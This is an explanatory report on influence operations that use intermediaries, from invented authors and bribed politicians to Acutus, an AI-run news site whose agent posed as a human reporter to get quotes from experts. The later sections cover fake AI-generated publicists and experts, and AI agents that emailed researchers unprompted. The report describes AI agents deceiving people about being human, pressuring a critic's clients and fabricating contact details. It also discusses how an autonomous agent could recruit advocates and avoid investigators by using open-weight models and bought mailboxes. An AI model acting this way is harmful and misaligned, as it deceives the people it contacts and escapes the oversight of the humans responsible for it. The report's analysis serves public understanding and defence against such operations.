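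The deal went ahead even though the fake investor, Grigoriann, was not very carefully invented. His representative misspelled his name in at least four emails. He arrived an hour early for an online meeting set for 5 p.m. Paris time, when it was 5 p.m. in Moscow, and then searched for the time in Paris. The evidence prosecutors could use was technical and financial. On about 39 occasions, someone had opened the email accounts of Grigoriann and his representative from the same internet address at around the same time. Thirty transfers came through shell companies in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Mauritius, including a payment of $318,800 labelled as being for iPhones.

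### Authors who did not exist

A state that invents an author does not have to pay one or answer an author's questions about the investor. The intermediary is then the outlet, whose editors vouch for someone they have not met when they publish the work.

In February 2016 someone calling herself Alice Donovan, "a beginner freelance journalist", emailed a story to CounterPunch, a left-wing American site. CounterPunch's *Go Ask Alice* (2017) reports that she sent roughly a dozen submissions over about twenty months, and that the site published five without paying for them. One of the five was about ransomware, and the rest criticised US policy in Syria and Venezuela. The site's editors later found 28 stories under her name on more than a dozen sites of both the left and the right. DFRLab's *#TrollTracker* (2018) reports that special counsel Robert Mueller's 2018 indictment of Russian military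 intelligence officers listed her among their "fictitious American persons". The Stanford Internet Observatory's *New White Paper on GRU Online Operations Puts Spotlight on Pseudo-Think Tanks* describes fake authors and fake research institutes as a regular part of that service's methods.

The FBI had been following Donovan's emails from early on, in an operation code-named NorthernNight, according to a *Washington Post* investigation carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Kremlin trolls burned across the internet as Washington debated options* (2017). The FBI did not warn the editors, who found out in November 2017 when a *Post* reporter who had seen an FBI document rang to ask what they knew about her. They then spent three weeks trying to find out whether she existed. She had two email addresses, a Twitter account and a list of publications, but no interviews, no recognisable photograph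 and only 49 followers. They were finally persuaded that something was badly wrong because one of her articles had appeared word for word on other sites, under another writer's name, on the day she sent it in.

A larger network placed articles praising the United Arab Emirates and attacking Qatar, Turkey and Iran. The Daily Beast's *Right-Wing Media Outlets Duped by a Middle East Propaganda Campaign* identified at least 19 invented authors who published more than 90 opinion pieces in 46 outlets in about a year. The best known was "Raphael Badani", supposedly a geopolitical risk consultant, whose photographs came from a San Diego businessman and his wife. The Daily Beast did not establish who ran the network, so a state may not have been behind it. Marc Owen Jones, an academic in Qatar, first noticed suspicious posts by some of the supposed authors. Reporters then found that they promoted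 one another, had opened Twitter accounts in the same two months, and wrote for two websites that shared an analytics account and an IP address.

The outlets reacted differently. Several silently deleted the articles, while the *Washington Examiner* replaced its piece with an explanation. *Human Events* kept its article, said it had found no factual errors, and adopted the argument as its own. That was more candid than a silent deletion, but it was also the best result the network could have hoped for, because a real publication now endorsed a nonexistent author's argument more strongly than it had before the exposure. *International Policy Digest* took down one of the network's articles in September 2019 because of its sourcing, but within two months it had published another of the network's invented authors.

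### Politicians who carry the message

Officials can lend credibility to an influence network without anyone approaching them. Nathalie Goulet, a French senator, publicly praised an article attacking Facebook for appointing a Yemeni Nobel laureate to its oversight board. The author, "Lin Nguyen", belonged to the Badani network. When The Daily Beast told her this, Goulet said she would be careful in future.

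Other operations go to politicians directly. In March 2024 the Czech government imposed sanctions on Voice of Europe, a news site based in Prague, and on Viktor Medvedchuk, a pro-Russian Ukrainian politician who the government said was behind the site. Voice of Europe ran interviews with members of the European Parliament and other politicians, and press reports based on intelligence sources said that some of them had also taken money. That May the European Union added its own sanctions, and the German parliament lifted the immunity of one of its members so that prosecutors could investigate him. He denied having been paid. The sanctions show that governments had concluded that an apparently ordinary news site was working for Moscow, but neither they nor the lifted immunity establish whether any politician was paid for what he said. A politician who gave the site an unpaid interview may not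 have known about its links to Moscow.

Payment has since been proved in a related British case. Nathan Gill, a former member of the European Parliament and later the leader of Reform UK in Wales, pleaded guilty in September 2025 to eight counts of bribery. He had taken money from Oleg Voloshyn, a Ukrainian politician from Medvedchuk's party, to make statements that helped Russia's case, including speeches in the parliament. Police had found messages between the two men on Gill's phone. The judge sentenced him to ten and a half years in prison. Gill made the statements in 2018 and 2019, and listeners did not learn for more than six years that he had been paid to make them.

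### Articles written with AI

AI tools already do some of the writing in such operations. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts of Chinese origin that were producing long Spanish-language articles critical of the United States. Mainstream news outlets in Latin America had published some of these articles, sometimes as sponsored content. Readers would have seen them in a familiar newspaper, much as visitors to the German site in Anand and colleagues' experiment saw an unknown sponsor's item on a page they trusted.

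People still decided what this operation would say and got the articles into the newspapers, while the model wrote the text. It was therefore closer to Peace Data with cheaper writers than to an agent choosing its own spokespeople. It came to light in a new way, because the company that supplied the writing tool could see what its customers were asking for.

### What the operations cost and how they came out

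| Operation | Cost of the intermediary | Time to public exposure | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS campaign | No payment to Segal described | About four years from the first letter to the Soviet disavowal | US government publicity, later a Russian admission and opened archives |
| Peace Data | $75 to $250 an article | Nine months after the first articles | FBI tip to Facebook |
| Tenet Media | About $2.9 million on average for the three best-paid commentators | Ten months after launch | US criminal investigation |
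| Alice Donovan | Nothing | 22 months after the first email | Leaked FBI document |
| Raphael Badani network | No payment reported | About a year | An academic's suspicion and a reporter's investigation |

Intermediaries' costs differ by a factor of many thousands, and the expensive ones cost more because they brought an audience. People with less reach are cheap to hire, even when the job takes more effort than writing. Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017) reports that the Internet Research Agency spent almost $80,000 over two years, or around $800 a person, on roughly 100 American activists, who organised about 40 rallies without knowing who was paying.

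Readers exposed none of these operations, and editors seldom did. In the three Russian cases since 2016, the decisive information came from investigators who could read private messages or trace money. The Badani network is the exception, because its members left so many of their connections publicly visible.

These operations were clumsy largely because they lacked skilled labour. Donovan's handlers copied articles because writing 28 good ones takes time, and one of her pieces put "USD" after figures that already had a dollar sign. One person played both the Tenet investor and his three representatives, and sometimes mixed up the roles. Lacusta tweeted only on weekdays, within a shift of about eight hours. An AI agent could write a fresh article for every outlet in fluent English, keep nineteen biographies consistent, and answer an editor at any hour. It could also read a freelancer's entire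 published work before offering them a column.

The labour shortage had also forced a choice between making many contacts and making convincing ones. The Internet Research Agency ran thousands of accounts between 2014 and 2017, but by the time of Peace Data it ran only 13 on Facebook and took more care over each. An AI agent would not have to make that choice. It would also have less need to hire writers, since one advantage of Peace Data's freelancers was that they made no basic mistakes in English, though their names and contacts would still be useful.

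Payments would be harder to eliminate. An agent needs an account that somebody has opened, and large sums leave the kind of records cited throughout the Tenet indictment. Small cryptocurrency payments might attract less notice, but a commentator who expects $400,000 a month will want a contract with a company. The easiest way to avoid the problem is to find people who need no payment, which is one reason to expect agents to persuade experts rather than hire them.

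Asking for a call is a weaker check on identity than it used to be, because an AI agent can now get through one with synthetic speech and video. "Grigoriann" avoided an ordinary phone call by proposing WhatsApp or Zoom, and CounterPunch would have liked to hear Donovan's voice. If someone asked to meet in person or speak to a former colleague, an agent would still have to recruit a human helper, who could later expose it.

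Tenet's founders gossiped about "the Russians" in writing, and Soviet-bloc officers boasted to their allies. An AI agent acting alone has no colleagues who could defect or be careless in these ways, but it does leave records with the company that runs the model, the email provider and everyone it has written to. It can delete only its own copies. The Stasi destroyed most of its files on the AIDS campaign, but historians learned about the campaign from copies of messages in Sofia. If an agent runs on a rented server and uses a model whose weights anyone can download, no model company holds records of its activity, and the recipients' inboxes become the most important archive.

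Investigators might also no longer know in advance whom to watch. The FBI was already watching Russian intelligence when Donovan began to write, and governments keep lists of hostile services, their front companies and the banks they prefer. An agent that pursues an aim nobody gave it would not be on those lists. Investigators would have to start from its messages, as Jones did with the Badani network, and those messages would contain fewer of the mistakes that helped him.

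All of these operations were eventually exposed, so the average time to exposure leaves out those still hidden and is a poor guide to how long a typical operation lasts. Cases also come to light more easily when they involve money, many participants or a government that American agencies already watch. An official who repeated a foreign service's argument after one good conversation, without being paid, would probably not appear in any indictment or archive. The people who ran these operations also liked to exaggerate their influence, which inflates the claims of success. Two former Stasi officers spent years taking credit for the AIDS story, but Geissler and Sprinkle think they had done almost nothing.

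## AI agents that pose as people to reach journalists and experts

The Wire by Acutus, a news site that launched on 29 December 2025, is the clearest case so far of an AI agent posing as a human reporter to get experts to talk. The site appears to have used software for work that people did in earlier cases, when Peace Data hired writers and someone typed Alice Donovan's emails. In under four months it published 94 articles, on subjects from AI policy and Senate races to pharmacy reform and cryptocurrency, without a byline or a named editor. It called its output "expert-sourced journalism".

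In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI advocacy group Encode, received an email from an Acutus reporter, Michael Chen, asking for comment on an AI bill in Tennessee. The email gave the full title of an article that Chen had supposedly not yet written, and offered only a written question-and-answer. Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston reported finding no sign that a Michael Chen worked at Acutus. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* describes an email Chen sent in February, which asked PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to developing the most powerful AI systems, to respond to an article about "escalating anti-AI radicalism".

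### From topic to published article

Acutus's developers had left the code of its editorial interface in a file that every visitor's browser downloaded. A public web address also returned the site's whole story database, including records of how each article went through editing. From these, Johnston worked out how the site probably operated:

1. An operator creates a "topic" by filling in a form. One field holds background for the AI to use when it thinks up questions and writes the story. Another holds suggested questions for "the AI interviewer".
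2. A "reporter agent" collects written answers from experts and uploads them for review.
3. The operator clicks "Generate Story Draft", and can click "Regenerate" to get a different one.
4. An AI reviewer checks the draft's style, quotations, sources and facts, and proposes corrections.
5. The operator publishes the article, which also goes into a feed that other publishers may reprint.

The operators spent little time on the last two steps. The median time between settling the reviewer's first and last objections was 44 seconds, and publication typically followed 10 seconds later. The reviewer's overall verdict on 42 of the 94 articles was that they needed revision, but Acutus published them anyway.

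Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, flagged 69% of the articles as fully AI-generated and 28% as partly so, and attributed the remaining three to humans. Detectors make mistakes, but some entries in the database also include a field called "aiOriginalText", which stores a passage as it stood before the reviewer corrected it. Together, these findings are very strong evidence that software wrote most of Acutus's articles.

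The evidence about the interviews is a little weaker. The interface has a page for interviews that the agent has submitted, but Johnston quotes only the message that appears when there are none. This shows that the developers meant the agent to submit interviews, but not that it ever did. The emails signed "Michael Chen" provide much of the missing evidence, since Pangram also flagged the one to Calvin as fully AI-generated. An agent very probably wrote that email, though a person may have chosen Calvin as a target or pressed "send".

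Some quotations did not come from interviews. Johnston found many that matched material already on the web. Others came from unnamed Republican Senate staffers and strategists, whose remarks neatly suited whichever interest the article favoured. He suspects that somebody typed these in by hand.

### What a professor's name added

Joseph Fuller, a professor at Harvard Business School, gave Acutus a comment for an article on hiring people for their skills. The article appeared eight days before a bill on skills-based federal contracting went to the House floor. Fuller then linked to the article on LinkedIn and described Acutus as "a production of a number of independent journalists". Johnston infers that Fuller was answering questions from software posing as a human. This is likely given the site's design, but the post doesn't show how the questions reached him.

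Fuller's quotation gave one Acutus article a real specialist with a real record, and his post recommended the whole site to people who trusted him. The post was probably more useful to Acutus, because an expert who received an email from Michael Chen and looked up the site could have found a Harvard professor vouching for it. The writers already at Peace Data reassured later recruits in much the same way. Fuller may have believed everything in his comment, but he was mistaken about who had asked for it.

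Acutus also seems to have used its questions to put pressure on people. In one article, it attacked John Sherman, a broadcaster who campaigns on AI safety, for saying on his podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus reported that it had contacted every client of Sherman's unrelated video business to ask whether they would keep working with him. None agreed to comment, but Acutus claimed that one had privately indicated it no longer worked with him. If those emails went out as described, Sherman could have lost work even if nobody read the article. A client would have had much more reason to distance itself from him if it believed a reporter was asking than if it knew the reporter was a program.

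### Who was behind Acutus

The best evidence about the operator points to Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public-relations firm. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to Acutus. Patrick Hynes, the president of Novus, had written one and shared another. An Acutus article also quoted Hynes praising New Hampshire's governor for cutting red tape in housing. Novus lists the state's home builders' association as a client.

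Other Acutus coverage also matched Novus's client list. In January 2026 Acutus published an article attacking pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that run drug coverage for insurers, ten days before President Trump signed a law reforming them. PhRMA, the drug manufacturers' trade group, had lobbied for that reform and is a Novus client. The article quoted nobody from PhRMA, but its internal source log listed "PhRMA statements". All this makes it likely that Novus ran the site or supplied it with material, though Johnston cites no contract, payment or admission that would prove it.

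His headline goes further and links Acutus to "OpenAI's super PAC", meaning Leading the Future, a $125 million political committee. According to Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists*, the committee launched in August 2025 to oppose state regulation of AI and support candidates who favour the industry. The link is the consultancy Targeted Victory, another Novus client, whose chief executive co-founded the committee. About 15% of Acutus's articles were about AI, and they made arguments similar to the committee's.

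This is thin evidence that the committee paid for anything. Targeted Victory has other clients and could have hired Novus for work unrelated to Acutus. A public-relations firm promoting several clients also explains the other 85% of the articles better than a single AI-industry backer does. Landymore, in *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, calls the links circumstantial and "not a smoking gun". Johnston is also an interested party, since he believes the same political network targeted him with an anonymous account on X.

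Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* reports that OpenAI and Leading the Future have since distanced themselves from the site. Gizmodo quotes a more general statement in which OpenAI denied directing the committee or having "visibility into their operations". OpenAI also said that support for the committee from its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife was personal. They each gave the committee $12.5 million in 2025.

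According to Plagiarism Today, Acutus had almost no traffic or engagement and stopped publishing once Johnston exposed it. Its developers may have had AI systems in mind as well as human readers. They gave AI companies' web crawlers liberal access and added a file for language models that described the site as independent journalism. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) found that ChatGPT was drawing on anonymous sites that posed as local news in key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. A site with few visitors could therefore still reach voters through a chatbot's answers, though nobody has shown that Acutus did.

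### Publicists who do not exist

Acutus invented a reporter to approach experts. Other operations invent publicists and experts to approach reporters, usually for commercial reasons.

In July 2026 a fake publicist called June Barton offered Maggie Harrison Dupré, a reporter at Futurism, an interview with the founder of a wellness app called RiseGuide. The app and its founder were real, but Barton's headshot carried the watermark of a website that generates faces. In *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, Harrison Dupré (2026) traced Barton's web domain to Movchan Agency, a British public-relations firm. The founder confirmed that he employed the agency but said he had not known about its methods.

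Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026) reports more than a dozen invented publicists. The agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, said that email providers had begun to distrust its domain. As a stopgap, the agency bought "pre-warmed" domains, which have a sending history that helps mail get past spam filters, and these came with names and pictures. She said the problem began a few months earlier, but the freelance journalist Ellen Chang found pitches in her inbox from October 2025. In one, the supposed publicist had arranged a meeting in Los Angeles to discuss a conference in Las Vegas.

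If Movchan's explanation is accurate, the false identities were partly a way to get past spam filters. An AI agent without a reputation would face the same filters, and it could also buy a used mailbox.

It is less clear how much else AI did. It generated some of the faces, but a person may have written the pitches. The agency had no obvious need for the deception, since its real staff had already arranged several interviews with Tech.eu. One interviewee, the chief executive of an AI company, guessed that about 70% of the unsolicited email he now receives is AI-generated outreach from fake identities.

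RiseGuide paid for publicity, and a contractor decided to use invented people to get it. Anyone who traced the pitch back to RiseGuide would have found a company that had an honest aim and did not know the people were invented.

A similar figure appeared in April 2026 at the restructuring firm Coots & Boots. Roush (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the firm's receptionist had never heard of Emilia Carrière, its supposed head of communications. Carrière had no online presence, despite supposedly having spent more than a decade in the business.

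### Experts who do not exist

Reporters in a hurry often post questions on request services such as Qwoted and ResponseSource, where publicists and specialists reply with comments. This suits an AI agent posing as an expert, because the reporter makes the first contact and already wants a quote.

The best-known British example is Barbara Santini, supposedly a psychologist in London. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, found her in *Vogue*, *Metro*, *Cosmopolitan* and *The i*, commenting on subjects from friendship in old age to astral projection. In *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts*, Waugh (2025) explains that a publicist for businesses including a sex-toy website had answered reporters' questions in Santini's name. In *Named*, Waugh (2026) lists more than 50 experts who appeared not to exist and had featured over 1,000 times in the British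 press by January 2026. Some agencies also invent members of the public. In *Dubious PR agencies are bombarding journalists with fake content*, Waugh (2025) describes one that supplied accident-prone lottery winners whom nobody could trace.

These totals don't show how common such experts are among all the people newspapers quote. *Faces of fakery* (Waugh and Ponsford, 2026) gives a closer estimate, based on 250 articles that quoted experts, 50 from each of five British titles. In 24 of the 250, or nearly 10%, the expert did not exist, could not be traced or had no name. The true rate for the press as a whole is probably lower, because Waugh and Ponsford chose titles that had published fake experts before, and an expert who can't be traced online may still be real.

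In a later case, Dr Eleni Nicolaou, supposedly an art therapist from Cyprus, appeared in the media more than 30 times within months, including in *Forbes*, *Vice* and *Glamour*. On one psychology website she described helping someone "finally feel their grief". Waugh (2026), in *Prominent art therapist quoted by Vice, Forbes and others is AI-generated*, found no sign that she had a practice, and found that every profile of her led back to a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits. Qwoted removed her after finding that her details were false.

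Nicolaou acquired dozens of press appearances in a few months. This weakens one argument that an invented person is a poor substitute for a real one, which is that a convincing record takes years to build. A reporter who searched for her name would have seen her in *Forbes* and *Glamour*, and would have noticed that something was missing only by looking for a clinic or a professional registration.

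The usual motive for creating a fake expert is to get newspapers to link to a company's website. A link raises the site in search results, so the company gains from the newspaper's standing even if readers ignore the expert's advice, which is often harmless. A campaign with a political aim could build up an expert in the same way, by having her talk about sleep and home offices for a year before she said anything about AI regulation. None of the cases that Press Gazette describes followed this pattern, and a reporter would have more reason to check someone who was commenting on a disputed law.

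AI has made this kind of fraud much simpler, but it is still easy to see who is running it. In *Journalist response platform plays ‘whack-a-mole’ against AI deluge of PR content* (Waugh, 2026), a Qwoted manager describes business owners who hand their accounts to an assistant, who then uses ChatGPT to answer reporters' questions on any subject. The named expert and the company are real, but the answers lack expertise. Qwoted's chief executive was surprised that some reporters didn't mind a real expert using AI to write a comment, apparently because the expert's name was enough for them.

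### Letters to legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent American state legislators machine-written letters from invented people to test whether they could tell them from genuine ones. They describe the experiment, which is now mainly of historical interest, in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*.

Students wrote letters taking left-wing and right-wing positions on gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, on these letters and had it write new ones. A program then sent about 7,200 legislators four or five emails each, 32,398 in total, some written by students and some by GPT-3. The researchers counted replies because they reasoned that a busy office would ignore a letter that looked robotic.

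Legislators replied to the machine-written letters almost as often as to the human-written ones, with an overall gap of 2 percentage points. Reply rates were virtually the same for letters on guns and health care. GPT-3's letters on education got slightly more replies, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Its letters on policing, reproductive rights and taxes got fewer replies, though the gap was only about 4 points.

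A reply is a weak sign of influence, since an office may send one out of courtesy and then forget the letter. The students' letters were not from real constituents either, so the experiment compares two kinds of fabricated message. It does show that the machine's writing seldom exposed a letter as fake. When it did, the cause was an error that a current model would rarely make, such as having "Rebecca Johnson" introduce herself as a single father.

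Before language models, mass fabrication was easy to spot because it was repetitive. When the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on internet regulation in 2017, only 6% of the 21.7 million it received were unique. Kreps and Kriner expected language models to remove that clue by writing every letter differently.

A dispute in southern California shows how hard it can be to investigate a suspicious flood of comments. The region's air-quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments opposing its proposed clean-heat rules, and its board then rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Canary Media reports that a consultant with industry ties had hired CiviClick, an advocacy software firm, to deliver the emails. According to Government Technology, the regulator's cybersecurity team asked a small number of the supposed senders whether they had written or authorised the comments. Of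 the five who answered, two said they had and three said they knew nothing about them. Forgetfulness may not explain the three denials, but five replies are far too few to estimate how many of the comments were false, and the regulator drew no conclusion.

Legislators' offices have also changed a lot since 2020. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that members of Congress and their staff use AI to sort constituents' mail, prepare questions for hearings and draft amendments. A language model may now screen an agent's letter before a person sees it. An aide who reads only the model's summary won't see the clumsy phrases that made some legislators suspicious of GPT-3.

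### People set the aims

Where the motive is known, people chose what to promote. The Movchan pitches were for paying clients, the fake experts earned links for businesses, and Kreps and Kriner assigned GPT-3 its opinions. At Acutus, the process began with a form for a person to fill in. None of these cases is evidence of an AI system looking for spokespeople on its own initiative.

Acutus is the closest case to this danger because an agent probably contacted the experts itself, and at least one prominent expert seems to have answered in good faith. It is unclear who chose the experts. An operator may have given the software a list of names, in which case the agent was doing a publicist's clerical work. But if the software read about the Tennessee bill and chose to contact Calvin, it was already doing the part of the job that requires judgement, and a system with its own aim would need to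 change little more than the topic entered in the form.

The known cases involved careless mistakes that would have taken a few minutes to fix. Acutus published its own source code, and the image of June Barton's face had a watermark.

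## AI systems that win human advocates without hiding what they are

Some agents that openly say they are AIs have come closer than Acutus to finding sympathetic people on their own initiative, and a few well-known researchers have replied to them. In other cases, people started long conversations with an AI system and then became advocates for it.

### The agent that wrote to Henry Shevlin

The best-documented approach by an AI agent is an email that Henry Shevlin, then a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, received in late February 2026. Alexander Yue, a physics and computer science student at Stanford, had written the agent in 306 lines of code. Fast Company Middle East reports that he gave a model web access, a memory that lasted between sessions and a limited amount of credit. He then let the model choose its own activities and identity.

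The agent named itself Aris, after Aristotle. In *AGI_fork*, a copy of the public record it kept, Aris reported that it woke on a schedule, read its notes, worked, saved the notes and stopped. It first ran on 25 February with a budget of $100. In twelve sessions it read about eight approaches to consciousness and personal identity. It also tried three times to get into a LinkedIn account, emailed Yue for help, and ran into a captcha when it tried to start a newsletter on Substack. By 27 February it had $61.39 left, enough for about 19 more sessions at that rate, and it noted a shift from reading to "writing and engagement".

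Aris wrote to three researchers. The email to Shevlin had the subject line "A note from an unusual reader" and related his recent paper to the agent's situation. The other two, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, did not answer. Shevlin did, but Aris never read his reply. Yue thought an error might be the cause, but Faisal (2026) says in *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* that the agent had used up its token budget.

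Shevlin also posted about the email on social media, which had more effect than his reply. Agents that had seen the post began writing to him with follow-up questions. He had not argued for anything on Aris's behalf, and both he and Yue warned people not to read too much into the exchange. But any agent with web search could learn from the post that he had written back. Faisal reports that agents have also been asking Shevlin for paid work since September. One called Pip, which said it was 12 days old and lived on iLands, offered to sell him a daily diary entry for $25.

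Yue took most of a month to come forward. By his account, the agent found the paper itself and decided to write because it was so interested, which would make this a clear example of contact that no person chose. His set-up still made such contact fairly likely. A model told to decide who it will become, and able to see its credit running out, has an obvious reason to turn to philosophy about minds and identity. Shevlin's explanation is that models tend to talk about consciousness because people do, and models learn from what people write.

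### The agents that wrote to Berg and Chalmers

In an email to Cameron Berg, "Isabella Cognita" said it was an AI agent running on Claude Opus 5. It told him that it had "first-person access" to the questions he studied, but that it was not making a claim about what kind of thing it was, according to nra.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta apziņas pētnieki saņem dīvainus e-pastus no mākslīgā intelekta* (2026), a Latvian summary of a *New York Times* report. Berg told the *Times* that he had received quite a few similar emails.

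Before the email, Berg (2025) had argued in *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* that nobody could reasonably dismiss the possibility that the most advanced AI systems are conscious. If he makes the same case next year, the email will not be the reason. Agents that choose recipients by their published work will often find people who already agree with them, so a list of sympathetic experts who have heard from agents would greatly overstate how many the agents had persuaded. People who already agreed can still be useful to a campaign, as Jakob Segal was to the KGB.

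David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University and one of the best-known writers on consciousness, also says he gets more and more of these emails. In *Впервые в истории*, Antipov (2026) relays a WIRED report that one came from an agent called Sammy Jankis, named after a character in the film *Memento*. Chalmers found its arguments interesting enough to reply, and a short correspondence followed.

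Chalmers was a harder case than Berg. In 2023 he judged it unlikely that the language models of the time were conscious, partly because they lacked stable feedback loops and unified agency. He also recommends studying what happens inside models instead of relying on what chatbots say about their feelings. By that standard, Sammy Jankis's account of itself should count for very little, but Chalmers, a busy and famous philosopher, still replied.

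It is unknown who set up Isabella Cognita or Sammy Jankis. Antipov notes that nobody has said who gave Sammy Jankis an email account or whether anyone told it to write to Chalmers, so the exchange is not evidence that a machine acted on its own initiative. A person could have produced either email with a one-line instruction to contact consciousness researchers. Yue's case is clearer only because he explained what he did and the agent's notes were public.

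Even an AI agent that discloses a lot about itself can leave unclear whether a person approved its decision to contact someone. Kgomo reproduces an email that "Sam Ellis" sent to Toby Ord on 2 September 2026, introducing itself as an AI agent and journalist. It was looking into agents that ask researchers for help or funding, and it said that a human operator reviewed its decisions about publication. Kgomo points out that a person who approves what an agent publishes has not necessarily approved whom it writes to.

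### Agents that failed

Winnie, the agent that told Pachal about its 113 emails to 63 organisations, had applied for a freelance job at his publication, claiming it could interview people for case studies. It got no interviews, and only Pachal replied.

Another applicant, Ash, did better. It began by saying that it was an AI agent and offered to write a free sample. Pachal asked for a 500-word guide to using the automation tool Zapier in a newsroom and had a draft within a day. He thought it might be publishable after a thorough edit and fact-check, but saw little reason to pay for something he could build himself. Pachal was a receptive editor, since part of his newsroom's purpose is to test AI.

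Most editors have less reason to be curious. In October 2026, WIRED published an investigation by Kate Knibbs into agents that pitch stories. According to Pachal's summary, Knibbs found that editors were dealing with a flood of AI pitches every day, and she traced three of the agents she profiled to one human creator. An editor who heard from all three could have assumed that different people were behind them, even if each agent had truthfully said it was an AI.

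The angriest response so far was to a thank-you email that asked for nothing. AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives AI models their own computers and email accounts and sets them goals. The goal for Christmas Day 2025 was to do random acts of kindness. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, used the project's logs to reconstruct what happened. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers and emailed two of them before writing to Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go. It found his address in the record of a code change, sent him six paragraphs of gratitude, logged this as "Act #3" and began looking for a fourth recipient. Pike wrote on Bluesky that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry.

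Agents in the same project had already sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks that autumn. The organisers reported that most of the emails contained errors or made-up information, and that the agents had invented most of the addresses. After Pike's complaint, they told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Willison first thought taking away their accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register new ones.

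Willison also noticed that some people blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the project, because the email to Pike named an Anthropic model. An agent that truthfully names its model can therefore mislead people about who is responsible for the agent.

### Why a few got answers

| Agent | Whom it wrote to | What it wanted | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aris | Three AI researchers | To discuss a paper | One reply and a public post |
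| Sammy Jankis | Chalmers; others unknown | To discuss the mind | A short correspondence |
| Ash | Pachal; others unknown | Freelance work | A trial assignment |
| Winnie | 63 organisations | Interviews | One reply, from a possible employer |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in AI Village | Pike and at least two other programmers | Nothing | A furious public post |

This table can't be used to estimate success rates. Aris got one reply from three emails, which is consistent with a true reply rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. Winnie reported every email it sent, whereas the public heard about Sammy Jankis because Chalmers answered. An unknown number of other agents may have written to philosophers without getting a reply.

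Still, relevance probably explains some of the difference. The email to Pike was all about his work, but it contained only what he already knew. Shevlin studies whether AI systems have minds, so an AI that discusses the question with him is also an example of what he studies. Few agents have that advantage with an expert. One writing to a pensions specialist would not, but one writing about how websites should treat AI agents would, because it could describe what happened when it tried to sign up for one. Self-declared agents may therefore get the best hearing on questions about AI itself, which are also the questions an AI system with its own aims would most want to influence.

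Research can also make a pitch relevant. Kgomo's correspondent Christopher named the real competitors of a publishing tool Kgomo was working on and said where the case for it was weak. This held Kgomo's attention, which a generic pitch would not have done. He worries that such emails will make the problem worse, because a plausible pitch takes several minutes to assess rather than the second it takes to reject a bad one.

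Novelty also helped Aris, but it's wearing off quickly. Shevlin posted about the email because he had seldom seen one like it. By mid-September, Things That Caught My Attention's *Dan, stop encouraging it* (2026) described agents that solicit work from freelancers and journalists as, in effect, "algorithmic spam". Shevlin now thinks he may need his own agent to filter the emails. If he gets one, other agents will have to get past it before they can appeal to his sympathy.

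What the agent asks for also matters. A philosopher who answers a stranger's question gives up a few minutes, but an organisation that agrees to a case study has to trust an unknown reporter to publish accurate information about it. Disclosure makes this harder because people lose trust in those who admit to using AI. Pachal suggests a simpler reason for the silence, which is that recipients see no reason to spend time on a request if the person behind the agent didn't think it was worth their own.

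Amanda Hoover, a reporter at Business Insider, built an AI agent and sent it to interview people in her place after telling them what it was. They agreed because they knew Hoover and because the experiment was about AI. The agent flattered them and missed follow-up questions, but they continued the interviews for her sake. An agent may therefore need only one human sponsor to get access to the people who trust that person.

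### People who came to speak for an AI

None of these experts publicly argued for an agent's goals. Most people who have done so first spent weeks or months talking to a system.

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began talking to the company's language model LaMDA in 2021 to test it for discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was a person and that Google should ask for its consent before experimenting on it. After managers rejected his case, he went to the *Washington Post*, which published his story in June 2022, and he released a transcript of his conversations. Google said its own review had found no evidence for his claim, and it dismissed him in July. Lemoine had little following before this, but his standing as a Google insider was enough to get LaMDA's supposed wishes into newspapers around the world.

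There is only weak evidence that LaMDA asked for this. In the transcript, Lemoine tells LaMDA he assumes it would like more people at Google to know it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA replies that it wants everyone to know it is a person. Lemoine also told WIRED that LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer. Lemoine had suggested a good deal to LaMDA, and a model trained to continue conversations plausibly would tend to accept its user's suggestions.

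Richard Dawkins, the evolutionary biologist who wrote *The Selfish Gene*, already had millions of readers when he described his long conversations with Claude in the online magazine UnHerd in 2026. He called it Claudia and concluded that it seemed to be conscious. Its understanding of a novel he was writing had deeply impressed him. He also asked, as an evolutionary question, what consciousness is for if a system without it can do all this. Nothing suggests that Claude sought him out or wanted a spokesman. Dawkins was more confident than Claude, which told him it was unsure whether it was conscious.

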